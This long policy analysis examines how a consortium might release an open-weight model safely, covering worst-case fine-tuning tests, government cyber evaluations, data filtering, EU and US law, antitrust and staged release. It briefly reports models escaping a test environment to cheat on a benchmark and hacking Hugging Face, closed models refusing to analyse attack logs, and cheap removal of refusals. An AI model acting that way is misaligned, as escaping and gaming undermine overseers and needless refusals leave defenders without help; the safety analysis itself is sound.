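The result still depends on how hard OpenAI tried and when. The weights of gpt-oss have not changed since August 2025, but others have had sixteen months to find better ways of training them and better software for running them. The biology tests also measure skills needed to make a weapon rather than whether a novice could make one. They might overstate the danger, since laboratory work is difficult in ways that written questions don't test.

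OpenAI took advice on its method from outside experts, including the independent evaluator METR. But its own staff did the worst-case fine-tuning, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High capability threshold. A consortium could copy the experiment and have the outside panel proposed for its safety case review the tests and make that judgment.

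It would also need to budget for the work. The example consortium's pathogen claim allows for $2.5 million of further training, so one full-scale attempt in biology and one in cybersecurity would cost $5 million, a fifth of the price of pre-training. The testers could run several smaller attempts and see whether the scores level off as they spend more. If scores are still rising after $250,000 of hostile training, the consortium has no good evidence for a claim that allows for $2.5 million.

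OpenAI's comparison with other open models would be a risky rule for a consortium. It makes sense for a single decision, since withholding a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already download prevents little harm. But if every developer may exceed the best open model by 5% on some test of dangerous skill, ten successive releases could raise the best score by 63% without anyone breaking the rule. A steward should therefore also set a limit that stays fixed when someone else publishes a stronger model.

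### What government testers found in 2026

OpenAI's comparisons have become outdated much faster than its method. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, closed models from four months earlier. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity as a precaution. A consortium whose model matched the best open ones could probably no longer argue, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that its model was below that level.

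AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The network had no defenders, so the test doesn't show what would happen to a well-protected company. A full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude model.

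AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity overall, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's later estimate for GLM-5.3 was six to seven months. The two estimates come from different tests, so it is hard to say whether the gap is still closing, but defenders have little time to prepare under either one.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model's safeguards in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when working as an agent on ten tasks that involved building working exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The first AILuminate measured refusals in single exchanges, which are poor evidence about a model that people now use mainly as an agent. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New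 Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that leading models behave very differently as agents, with open-weight models faring worst.

GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so this is stronger evidence of weak safeguards than of how much the model could help. The test with 30 requests is also small, so even a model that refused all 30 might comply with one similar request in ten.

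CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 showed why a steward should want private tests. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private programming test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai published no results of its own for cybersecurity or safeguards.

In their published tests of GLM-5.2, neither government repeated the more demanding worst-case experiment that OpenAI had run a year earlier on gpt-oss, a much weaker model. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place and calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI made no special effort to draw out the model's best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated open models.

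Both sets of results also came out after anyone could download GLM-5.2. The two institutes were quicker with Moonshot's Kimi K3, publishing a joint preliminary assessment (NIST, 2026) on 23 July, about a week before the date announced for the weights. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. That gave Moonshot no obvious reason to delay the release over cybersecurity, the only area the assessment covered. If the result had been more worrying, the company would still have had time to change its plans.

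### What filtering removes from a model

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI and AISI trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material that could help with biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, then a small classifier model to select which ones to remove.

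The filtered models scored about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects, but close to chance on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this training, and were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after pre-training.

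For the example consortium, applying the same filter to 15 trillion tokens would cost less than $10,000 in chip rental. Specialists' time to write and check the filter would cost much more. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing in the experiment, and the share should be smaller for a larger model, because the computing needed to filter depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model.

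The resistance looks less impressive next to the consortium's safety case, which allows for an attacker who spends $2.5 million. Training the consortium's 200-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens would cost only about $500. This comparison slightly understates the protection from filtering, because an attacker also has to find that much relevant text, which may be harder than renting chips. Still, the experiment doesn't prove that a filtered model is safe against a government or a wealthy company. The models tested were also about a thirtieth of the size of the consortium's, and a larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

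When the researchers put the missing dangerous information in the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could also use it. Filtering therefore supports the claim that the weights don't contain certain knowledge, but not the claim that the model can't help someone who has the right documents and doesn't understand them. This weakness matters more now than in 2025 because so many people run models as agents that search the web.

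OpenAI's method covers some of that gap, since the model it fine-tuned for biological misuse could browse the web. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss, so its results apply to a filtered model, but they don't show how much the filtering helped. A consortium could also filter the data first, then pay specialists to attack the finished model with search tools enabled.

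Besides requiring computing power, filtering may remove papers that a member needs to develop vaccines. The member could fine-tune a private derivative on those papers, but it would then have to guard that derivative as carefully as a dangerous model.

Data filtering is probably less suited to cybersecurity than to biology. A model can write useful software without knowing how to grow a pathogen, but many of the skills needed to find and fix a security hole are also needed to exploit it. If a consortium removed enough programming text to make its model bad at hacking, the model would probably also be bad at programming, and few members would pay for it.

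### Who should run the dangerous tests

Worst-case testing produces the kind of harmful model it is meant to prevent. OpenAI rightly kept its harmful versions of gpt-oss to itself. In the example consortium, such a version would be as easy to copy as the base model, and each of the nine organisations might feel entitled to a copy because it had helped pay for the work. The charter should state before training starts that no member will get one.

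The member with the best training team would have the skill to run the tests, but it also wants to use the model and would learn more about its dangerous capabilities than competitors would. An outside laboratory has less at stake, though it may lack the tools to train a 200-billion-parameter model well. The steward's engineers could help set up the training, then leave the laboratory's own staff to run the tests on machines nobody else can access. Afterwards the laboratory would delete the harmful fine-tuned weights, or store them securely if it expected to need them for the next review.

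A government institute could also test the weights. AISI and CAISI have experience with cyber tests, sell no models, and can draw on expertise that private laboratories may not have. But a consortium with members in several countries might not want to give unreleased weights to one government, and an institute can decline the work or take longer than the members like. A possible compromise is for two governments to test the same model and publish together, as in the joint assessment of Kimi K3.

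Members could also run hostile fine-tuning on their own, since they may hold copies of the base. Some would have good reasons, such as checking a product before launch. Their agreements should require them to ask the steward first and use secure machines.

The full results should go to the review panel and few other people, because others could use a detailed account of which training worked to repeat it. The nine delegates who vote on the release need only the limit the members set beforehand, the model's score, how much the laboratory spent trying to raise it, and the panel's strongest reason for doubt. They would have to trust the panel on the rest, which is uncomfortable for an organisation that has paid a ninth of the cost. But sending the details to nine companies would make a leak much more likely.

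The consortium should also promise the public a summary before anyone knows the results. There is some precedent for publishing findings without the dangerous parts: Gray Swan publishes each model's scores without the questions, and OpenAI published its comparisons without the hostile models. If the model fails before release, the consortium can say so and keep the weights private. If it fails a later test, the consortium should warn deployers quickly and withhold the details. The laboratory's contract should let it publish the summary itself if the consortium has not done so within, say, 90 days. Otherwise the members could release the model without disclosing a result they disliked.

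## Who is responsible in law: the consortium, its members or the companies that deploy

In the European Union, consortium members could not simply withhold a test result they disliked. The developer of a model as large as the example consortium's must assess its risks before release and answer questions from the European Commission, the EU's executive. California and New York have comparable laws, but they apply only to models trained with more computing power.

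| Rule | Line, in training operations | The example model, at 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | 10²³ | 180 times the line |
| EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1.8 times the line |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: frontier model | 10²⁶ | Less than a fifth of the line |

These thresholds determine only what a developer owes to regulators. If the model hurts somebody, courts apply the rules on defective products and negligence, which have no size threshold.

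### Who the provider is when nine organisations train a model

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets "provider". Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

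When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the European Commission (2025) usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it decides case by case and may treat the consortium itself as the provider instead. If the nine members set up a non-profit that publishes the model under its own name, the non-profit is clearly the provider. A laboratory hired to run the training would not be a provider, nor would Hugging Face just for hosting the files. Nvidia is plainly the provider in the Nemotron Coalition.

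If a consortium has no legal entity, a provider's duties will probably fall on whoever did most of the organising. BLOOM, the model trained by the BigScience project, passed the 10²³ FLOP training threshold, so it counts as a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines. Because it was on the market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. BigScience has wound down, and Hugging Face employed its programme managers, so the Commission could reasonably treat Hugging Face as the coordinator unless it regards BLOOM as pure research. Hugging Face would then have to write a copyright policy for BLOOM, which it probably didn't expect when it lent two people to a volunteer project.

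A consortium also has to watch when it places the model on the market, which can happen before public release. Offering the model through a hosted interface counts, as does copying it onto a customer's own machines. If the consortium gave its European members the finished weights three months before public release, the provider's duties might start on the day of that transfer. The members could reply that they are developers, not customers, but that would be harder to argue if the charter offered early access as a benefit of membership.

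The consortium could avoid these duties by clearly excluding any distribution or use in the EU. A company that then put the model into a European product would become the provider. But OpenMDW doesn't allow such an exclusion, and a European member would be unlikely to pay for a model it couldn't use at home.

### Why the open-source exemption would not help

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from supplying documentation to companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. All open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that none of these exemptions apply to models with systemic risk.

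Systemic risk means risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The example consortium couldn't get its model below this threshold by changing how it counts operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), estimates must be accurate to within 30%, and 30% less than 1.8 × 10²⁵ is still about 1.3 × 10²⁵. The count also includes the computing behind any existing weights that a developer starts from or merges, so splitting the training among nine sites would not reduce the total. Training on 8 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would bring the model just under the threshold, but the Commission can still designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if it is capable enough.

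The consortium could instead argue that its model is not among the most advanced. This argument would have some support, because many people think the threshold is out of date. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be covered. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

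The consortium would have to supply the evidence, such as test results, and the duties would continue while the Commission decided. Pointing to safeguards would not work, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk and not as proof that there is none. The nine members would also need to be careful about their advertising, because telling customers that the model is remarkable would contradict what the consortium tells the Commission.

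If the European Commission agreed, the exemption would be available again, but it would depend on the licence's terms. The licence must generally allow use for any purpose, though the Commission accepts specific safety terms that are proportionate to a significant risk and don't unfairly target particular users. A ban on making pathogens would probably qualify, but BLOOM's blanket ban on medical advice looks too broad. Z.ai's security review for hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue resembles the user-number thresholds that the Commission says disqualify a licence, though Z.ai could defend it as a safety term. The exemption also requires free access for anyone, so it would not cover months when only paying members had the weights.

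### What the provider has to do, and by when

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. The consortium would know this once its members had approved the training plan. It would then have to test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks it found, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Until the consortium released the model, the duty to protect the weights would apply to every copy, including any that members held.

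Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Signatories write a safety framework that sets out which risks they will accept, and confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. They carry out a full risk assessment before release and report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

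So the example consortium would have to settle its limits within about six weeks of approving the plan. Training alone would take three and a half months on 5,000 chips. The six-week deadline is useful for a group of nine because nobody would yet know which limit the model would exceed.

The framework must also describe who inside the provider is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A large company can assign these to its board, executives, risk department and auditors. The consortium could give oversight to a committee of its board, ownership to the head of training, support and monitoring to the safety staff, and assurance to the outside panel proposed for its safety case. The Code also requires the provider to give these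 people enough staff, money, information and computing power, so the members could not save money by denying the safety team the computing power it needs.

A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and should expect more requests for information.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure applies, and 3% exceeds €15 million only for organisations with a turnover above €500 million. The consortium's maximum fine would therefore probably be €15 million, more than half of what it paid to rent training chips.

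The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office prefers to talk to companies first and use its formal powers if that fails, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

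Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That is a serious threat for a hosted model, but if the weights are open, the Commission could only make the consortium take down its own files.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that companies that build on a model now have a channel for complaining to the AI Office about poor documentation or security. A hospital software company could use it to complain about the consortium, so deployers would have more leverage over the consortium than car makers have over the volunteers who write Linux.

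### When a deploying company takes on duties of its own

A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about $8.3 million in chip rental. The hospital software company's fine-tuning on a billion tokens used one five-thousandth of the threshold.

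The one-third threshold will rarely apply to people who make a model more dangerous. Someone can train away refusals for a few hundred dollars, and even an attacker who spent the full $2.5 million assumed in the consortium's safety case would stay well below the threshold. The Commission could still rely on the change in risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative. It chose that figure partly because an original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of small ones, so the consortium would have to include cheap hostile fine-tuning in its risk assessment.

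The software company has duties for its product, whether or not it changed the model. Under the Act, a model becomes part of an AI system when somebody adds components such as a user interface, and stricter rules apply to high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, including medical devices. They did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The later date might apply to the laboratory assistant if it counted as part of a medical device.

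The consortium could also become the provider of an AI system if it offered its reference assistant to the public through a chat window. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses is treated as intending those uses. The assumptions of use in the consortium's safety case could therefore also serve to exclude high-risk uses for legal purposes, provided its promotional material was consistent with them.

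### Whether a model is software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products containing software, most of which apply from 11 December 2027. It created a category called "open-source software steward" for organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but don't sell it. A steward must have a documented security policy and a way to handle vulnerabilities, cooperate with the authorities, and report some attacks and incidents. It can't be fined under the Act. A manufacturer has much heavier duties and can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover.

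The example consortium would fit the description of a steward fairly well if its model counted as software. The Act defines software as computer code, and a file of 200 billion numbers may not qualify. The program that loads the numbers and runs the model clearly qualifies, so the consortium would need a security policy for at least that part of its release. It is less clear whether a prompt that defeats the model's refusals would count as a vulnerability.

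If the consortium charged for hosted access or sold a supported version, it would risk becoming a manufacturer of that product. The deploying company is a manufacturer in either case, so it must check the components it uses, including free ones, and report any vulnerability it finds in a component to whoever maintains it. A shared safety case depends on fault reports, and this duty gives them some legal force, but only for security faults.

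### A wrong number in a hospital report

Suppose the laboratory assistant writes the wrong unit in a test report, nobody notices, and a doctor doubles a patient's drug dose, causing kidney failure. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The patient can sue the software company as the manufacturer. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also ease the burden of proof when a product is so complex that proving the case would be excessively difficult.

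The company's safety case would help its defence but would not settle the matter, because the court asks what safety people are entitled to expect. A patient may be entitled to expect errors in fewer than one draft in 4,000.

The company can't rely on a disclaimer against the patient. OpenMDW excludes the liability of those who supply the model, and the company may have written similar terms into its contract with the hospital. These terms can affect claims between the businesses, but the patient didn't agree to them, and the directive forbids manufacturers from limiting their liability to injured people by contract.

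The patient may be unable to claim against the consortium. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and its recitals presume that non-profits normally supply such software non-commercially. A manufacturer that builds the software into its own product is also liable for the software's defects. In this example, the software company would have to pay for a fault it did not cause and could not see.

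The directive's exclusion for non-commercial open-source software might not cover the consortium's model. Members who pay for early access are arguably buying the model, so a court might treat the whole arrangement as commercial. The directive also describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, and it is unclear whether courts will accept weights without the training data as equivalent. The AI Act has a separate test, which requires public weights, architecture and usage information, so a release could be open source under one law and not under the other.

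If the exclusion failed, the consortium could be liable as the maker of a defective component. The patient could then claim the full amount from either the consortium or the software company, and the two would argue afterwards about how to divide it.

Before it launches, a software company deploying the model should insist on a right to see the consortium's records, because a court may order it to explain a component that only people working for someone else can explain. A company that just downloaded the weights would have no contract in which to ask for that right.

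### What American law leaves to the courts

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report critical incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to resemble it. Neither would cover the example model, but a successor with 2.4 times as many parameters and training tokens would just pass their threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

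Even then, the consortium might avoid the heaviest duties. California requires a published safety framework only from developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. An affiliate is an organisation that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. In a consortium of nine equal members, none has control, so their revenue wouldn't count and the consortium could fall below the threshold even if its members were worth billions. The legislature probably didn't intend this, and a consortium that wanted to be trusted could publish the framework anyway.

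A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by order. Congress could override both statutes, but that wouldn't affect a model that neither covers. It would matter much more if Congress also blocked ordinary negligence claims.

To win such a claim, an injured person has to show that the consortium owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. If someone used a derivative to make a pathogen, the consortium would argue that the crime broke the chain of causation. The victims would answer that the consortium had foreseen this crime, since its safety case discusses it at length. A thorough safety case helps show that the consortium took care if the members followed it, but it counts heavily against the consortium if they voted to release the model after the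 panel had advised against it.

Setting safety standards for others can also create a duty. In 1996 the Supreme Court of New Jersey held the American Association of Blood Banks liable to a man who had caught HIV from a transfusion. The association didn't handle the blood, but it set standards for the blood banks that did, and it had been slow to recommend more screening. Courts in several other states have refused to hold standard-setters liable in this way. The example consortium would be more exposed to liability than the association was, because it would also have made the product.

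There is less guidance on base models themselves. After a 14-year-old user of Character.AI's chatbot died by suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim to proceed in May 2025 against Google as the supplier of a component in the chatbot. The companies settled in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was responsible. Google had a close relationship with the chatbot's makers, so a consortium would have a stronger defence if it had no ties to whoever downloaded its model.

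In Europe, national law mostly governs negligence. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025, so victims of deliberate misuse might have to bring different claims in different countries.

### What members gain by incorporating

If nine companies run a shared business for profit without setting up a legal entity, many American courts will treat them as partners, even if they never called themselves that. Each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. German law has a similar rule for the simple partnerships that companies often use for joint projects. Some American states give non-profit associations more protection, but the protection varies.

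Suppose a court awards $90 million to people the model harmed, and the consortium has $5 million in the bank. If the consortium is unincorporated, the victims could collect the full $90 million from its richest member, which would then have to recover $10 million from each of the other eight. If it is incorporated, the victims would normally get the $5 million and whatever its insurance paid.

Incorporation doesn't protect a member from liability for its own conduct. A member could still be sued if it hid a test result, trained part of the model carelessly or leaked the weights. Courts also sometimes ignore a corporation's separate existence when its owners have left it with far too little money for the risks it runs. If nine wealthy members left their non-profit with almost no money, a court would have good reason to hold them liable for what it owed.

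Insurance can fill part of the gap, but since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. The consortium would probably need a special policy, and an insurer may refuse to cover open weights that it can't monitor. In some countries, insurance can't pay regulatory fines.

Members can also promise to indemnify the non-profit, which means covering its losses up to an agreed amount. A fine of €15 million would come to about €1.7 million per member. The agreement should specify what happens when one member caused the loss, and it should still bind members after they leave, because claims may arrive years after release. A deploying company might also want an indemnity from the consortium. A non-profit that gives its model away can't indemnify everyone who uses it, but it could sell an indemnity to deployers that agree to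 follow the assumptions of use.

### When rivals agree to delay a release

Competition law generally allows companies to do research together. Under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. If the members notify the government within 90 days of signing, anyone who later wins a competition claim against the venture can recover only their actual losses, rather than three times that amount.

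EU rules exempt joint research between competitors that together hold no more than 25% of the relevant market. One condition is that every party gets full access to the final results as soon as they are available. This could conflict with a safety rule that withholds finished weights from members until testing ends. The consortium might argue that a model has no final result before its tests are complete, or it could do without the exemption and defend the arrangement on its merits.

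The example consortium's decision to hold back its own model is fairly easy to defend. In 2006 the US Supreme Court allowed a joint venture between Texaco and Shell to set one price for the petrol it sold, because a lawful venture must be able to make decisions about its own products. A release date is the same kind of decision. But incorporating does not exempt the members from competition law. In 2010 the court held that American football teams were still separate competitors when they licensed their logos through a company they jointly owned.

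It would be far riskier for the nine members to agree to delay their own models too. The American research law does not protect agreements that restrict how members supply their own products, and buyers could claim that rivals conspired to keep better products from them. One lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of harming people who pay for AI subscriptions by coordinating to slow development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

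Technical cooperation between rivals can be illegal even if they never discuss prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler, in meetings about exhaust-cleaning technology, not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A delay for safety testing has a much better purpose, but it is still an agreement between rivals to hold back a technical improvement, so the consortium's members would need evidence for that purpose.

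In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the Trump administration dismissed the bid as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao, coming from a different political direction, called the request a ruse (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*).

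The consortium may not need an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, the members could describe their release rules to the US Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favourable answer would not stop a private lawsuit, but it would make one harder to win.

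The design of the rules matters more than what the members call them. A court would find a delayed release easier to accept if the members set the safety limits before training, an outside panel applied them, and the delay ended once the model passed. Members should remain free to release their own models at any time and should not discuss prices or launch dates in safety meetings.

Early access is the weakest point. If members sell products built on the new model while withholding its weights from everyone else for six months on safety grounds, rivals will say the danger is an excuse. The members could answer that they run the model behind filters and logs, which open weights would lack. That answer is reasonable if the filters and logs exist and someone other than the members decided on the six-month delay.

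## Staged release: does neutrality help or hinder?

Competition law probably leaves the example consortium free to hold back its own model, but somebody has to decide how long to wait and who may use it in the meantime. Companies and open-source projects made similar decisions in 2026, when they restricted an AI model or kept a software flaw secret so that defenders could prepare. Anthropic decided alone who could use its model. Close to a hundred organisations had to keep a flaw in the programming language PHP secret, and some of them revealed it.

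### How Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to fix their own systems before attackers had a comparable model.

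The Linux Foundation was one of the launch partners, and Anthropic donated $2.5 million through it to two open-source security programmes. But Anthropic decided who got access, and even volunteer maintainers had to apply through one of Anthropic's programmes.

The partners used the model through hosted services, so they did not need copies of the weights, and Anthropic could cut off any of them. In October it opened three tiers of access to qualifying security professionals. Every step so far has been reversible, which is much easier to ensure when a company never intends to publish the weights.

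Anthropic sells access to closed models, so caution also suited its business in this case. That gives competitors an easy reason to doubt the decision, though it doesn't make the decision wrong. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might be the best place for such work in the medium term.

### Akrites and the Open Secure AI Alliance

When AI models find flaws this quickly, maintainers may receive the same report from several companies, or conflicting fixes. On 25 June the Linux Foundation announced Akrites, a joint response to this problem. *Linux Foundation and Industry Leaders Launch Akrites* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the founding members, which support a shared response team and a single confidential process for handling flaws. Maintainers keep control of their own projects, and Akrites steps in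 when an important package has no active maintainer. BLOOM could have benefited from a similar arrangement after BigScience wound down.

Fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them. Varun Badhwar, whose company Endor Labs is a founding member, said at the launch that fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws from recent months had a patch. If that is typical, most of the flaws that a model like Mythos finds will still be unpatched after a few months of early access.

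Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, launched in July, argues that defenders need open models. Its main example is an attack on Hugging Face that month. According to Axios, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Closed commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs. Hugging Face therefore ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

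OpenAI had kept the attacking models' weights private without preventing the attack, but the incident mainly shows that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves. A steward could meet that need by giving vetted defenders a copy before releasing the model to the public, though each extra copy could leak.

A week after the alliance's launch, members proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE with the system NASA runs for aviation. SAFE would notify affected organisations and turn its findings into tests and guidance. The draft recommends that no single vendor or industry segment control the findings.

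The example consortium could use SAFE to learn about faults from deployers it has never met. However, the drafters chose to focus on learning instead of enforcement, so a steward could receive warnings about a model through SAFE, but SAFE couldn't stop its release. The drafters also came from an alliance that campaigns for open models. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) shows how quickly that alliance grew, but its members are not neutral about openness because they all support it.

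### How an embargo works, and how the PHP embargo broke

An embargo is an agreement to keep a software flaw secret until a fix is ready. Whoever finds the flaw tells the developers privately. The developers write a patch, distributors prepare updated versions, and everyone publishes at once on an agreed date. Attackers can then find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, so users need to install the patch quickly.

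In October 2026 an embargo on two flaws in PHP, which runs about 70% of websites, broke just before the fixes were ready. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* that the security firm Calif found them in August through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. According to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, one advisory was opened on 27 August, and the final version of its fix, which changed 390 files, came on 18 October. The PHP security team planned to publish on 22 October.

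The flaws stayed secret for almost eight weeks. On 20 October somebody posted their catalogue numbers on the forum Hacker News, Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. That person had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread even though it deleted the original, according to Constantin (2026) in *A structural failure*.

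The PHP team moved its release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but the software company Chainguard published fixed versions at 07:41. Barnes (2026) gives both sides of the dispute in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Chainguard's head, Dan Lorenc, said that other security companies had confirmed attacks and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, replied that people had only been probing for the flaw and that nobody had reported a successful attack. He also said Chainguard had acted without contacting the PHP team.

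Barnes sides with the foundation, because somebody is always probing and such a low standard would end any embargo. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, which fits either account, since an attempt need not succeed. Lorenc's better argument was that his company, Chainguard, had found the bug easily with its own tools and a frontier model given a basic prompt, so attackers could have done the same. But one of the original researchers had already told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP, so it knew where to look.

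Chainguard was also a founding member of Akrites. At the launch, Lorenc had praised Akrites for coordinating fixes for flaws "with maintainers still in control". A member can sincerely support a shared process and still break it when that member thinks the others are making a dangerous mistake.

The outcome was better than many people had feared. Hundreds of websites went offline while their owners waited for the patches or installed them, but Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that a wave of mass hacks was largely averted. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The embargo probably helped, because most of the preparation happened before the leak.

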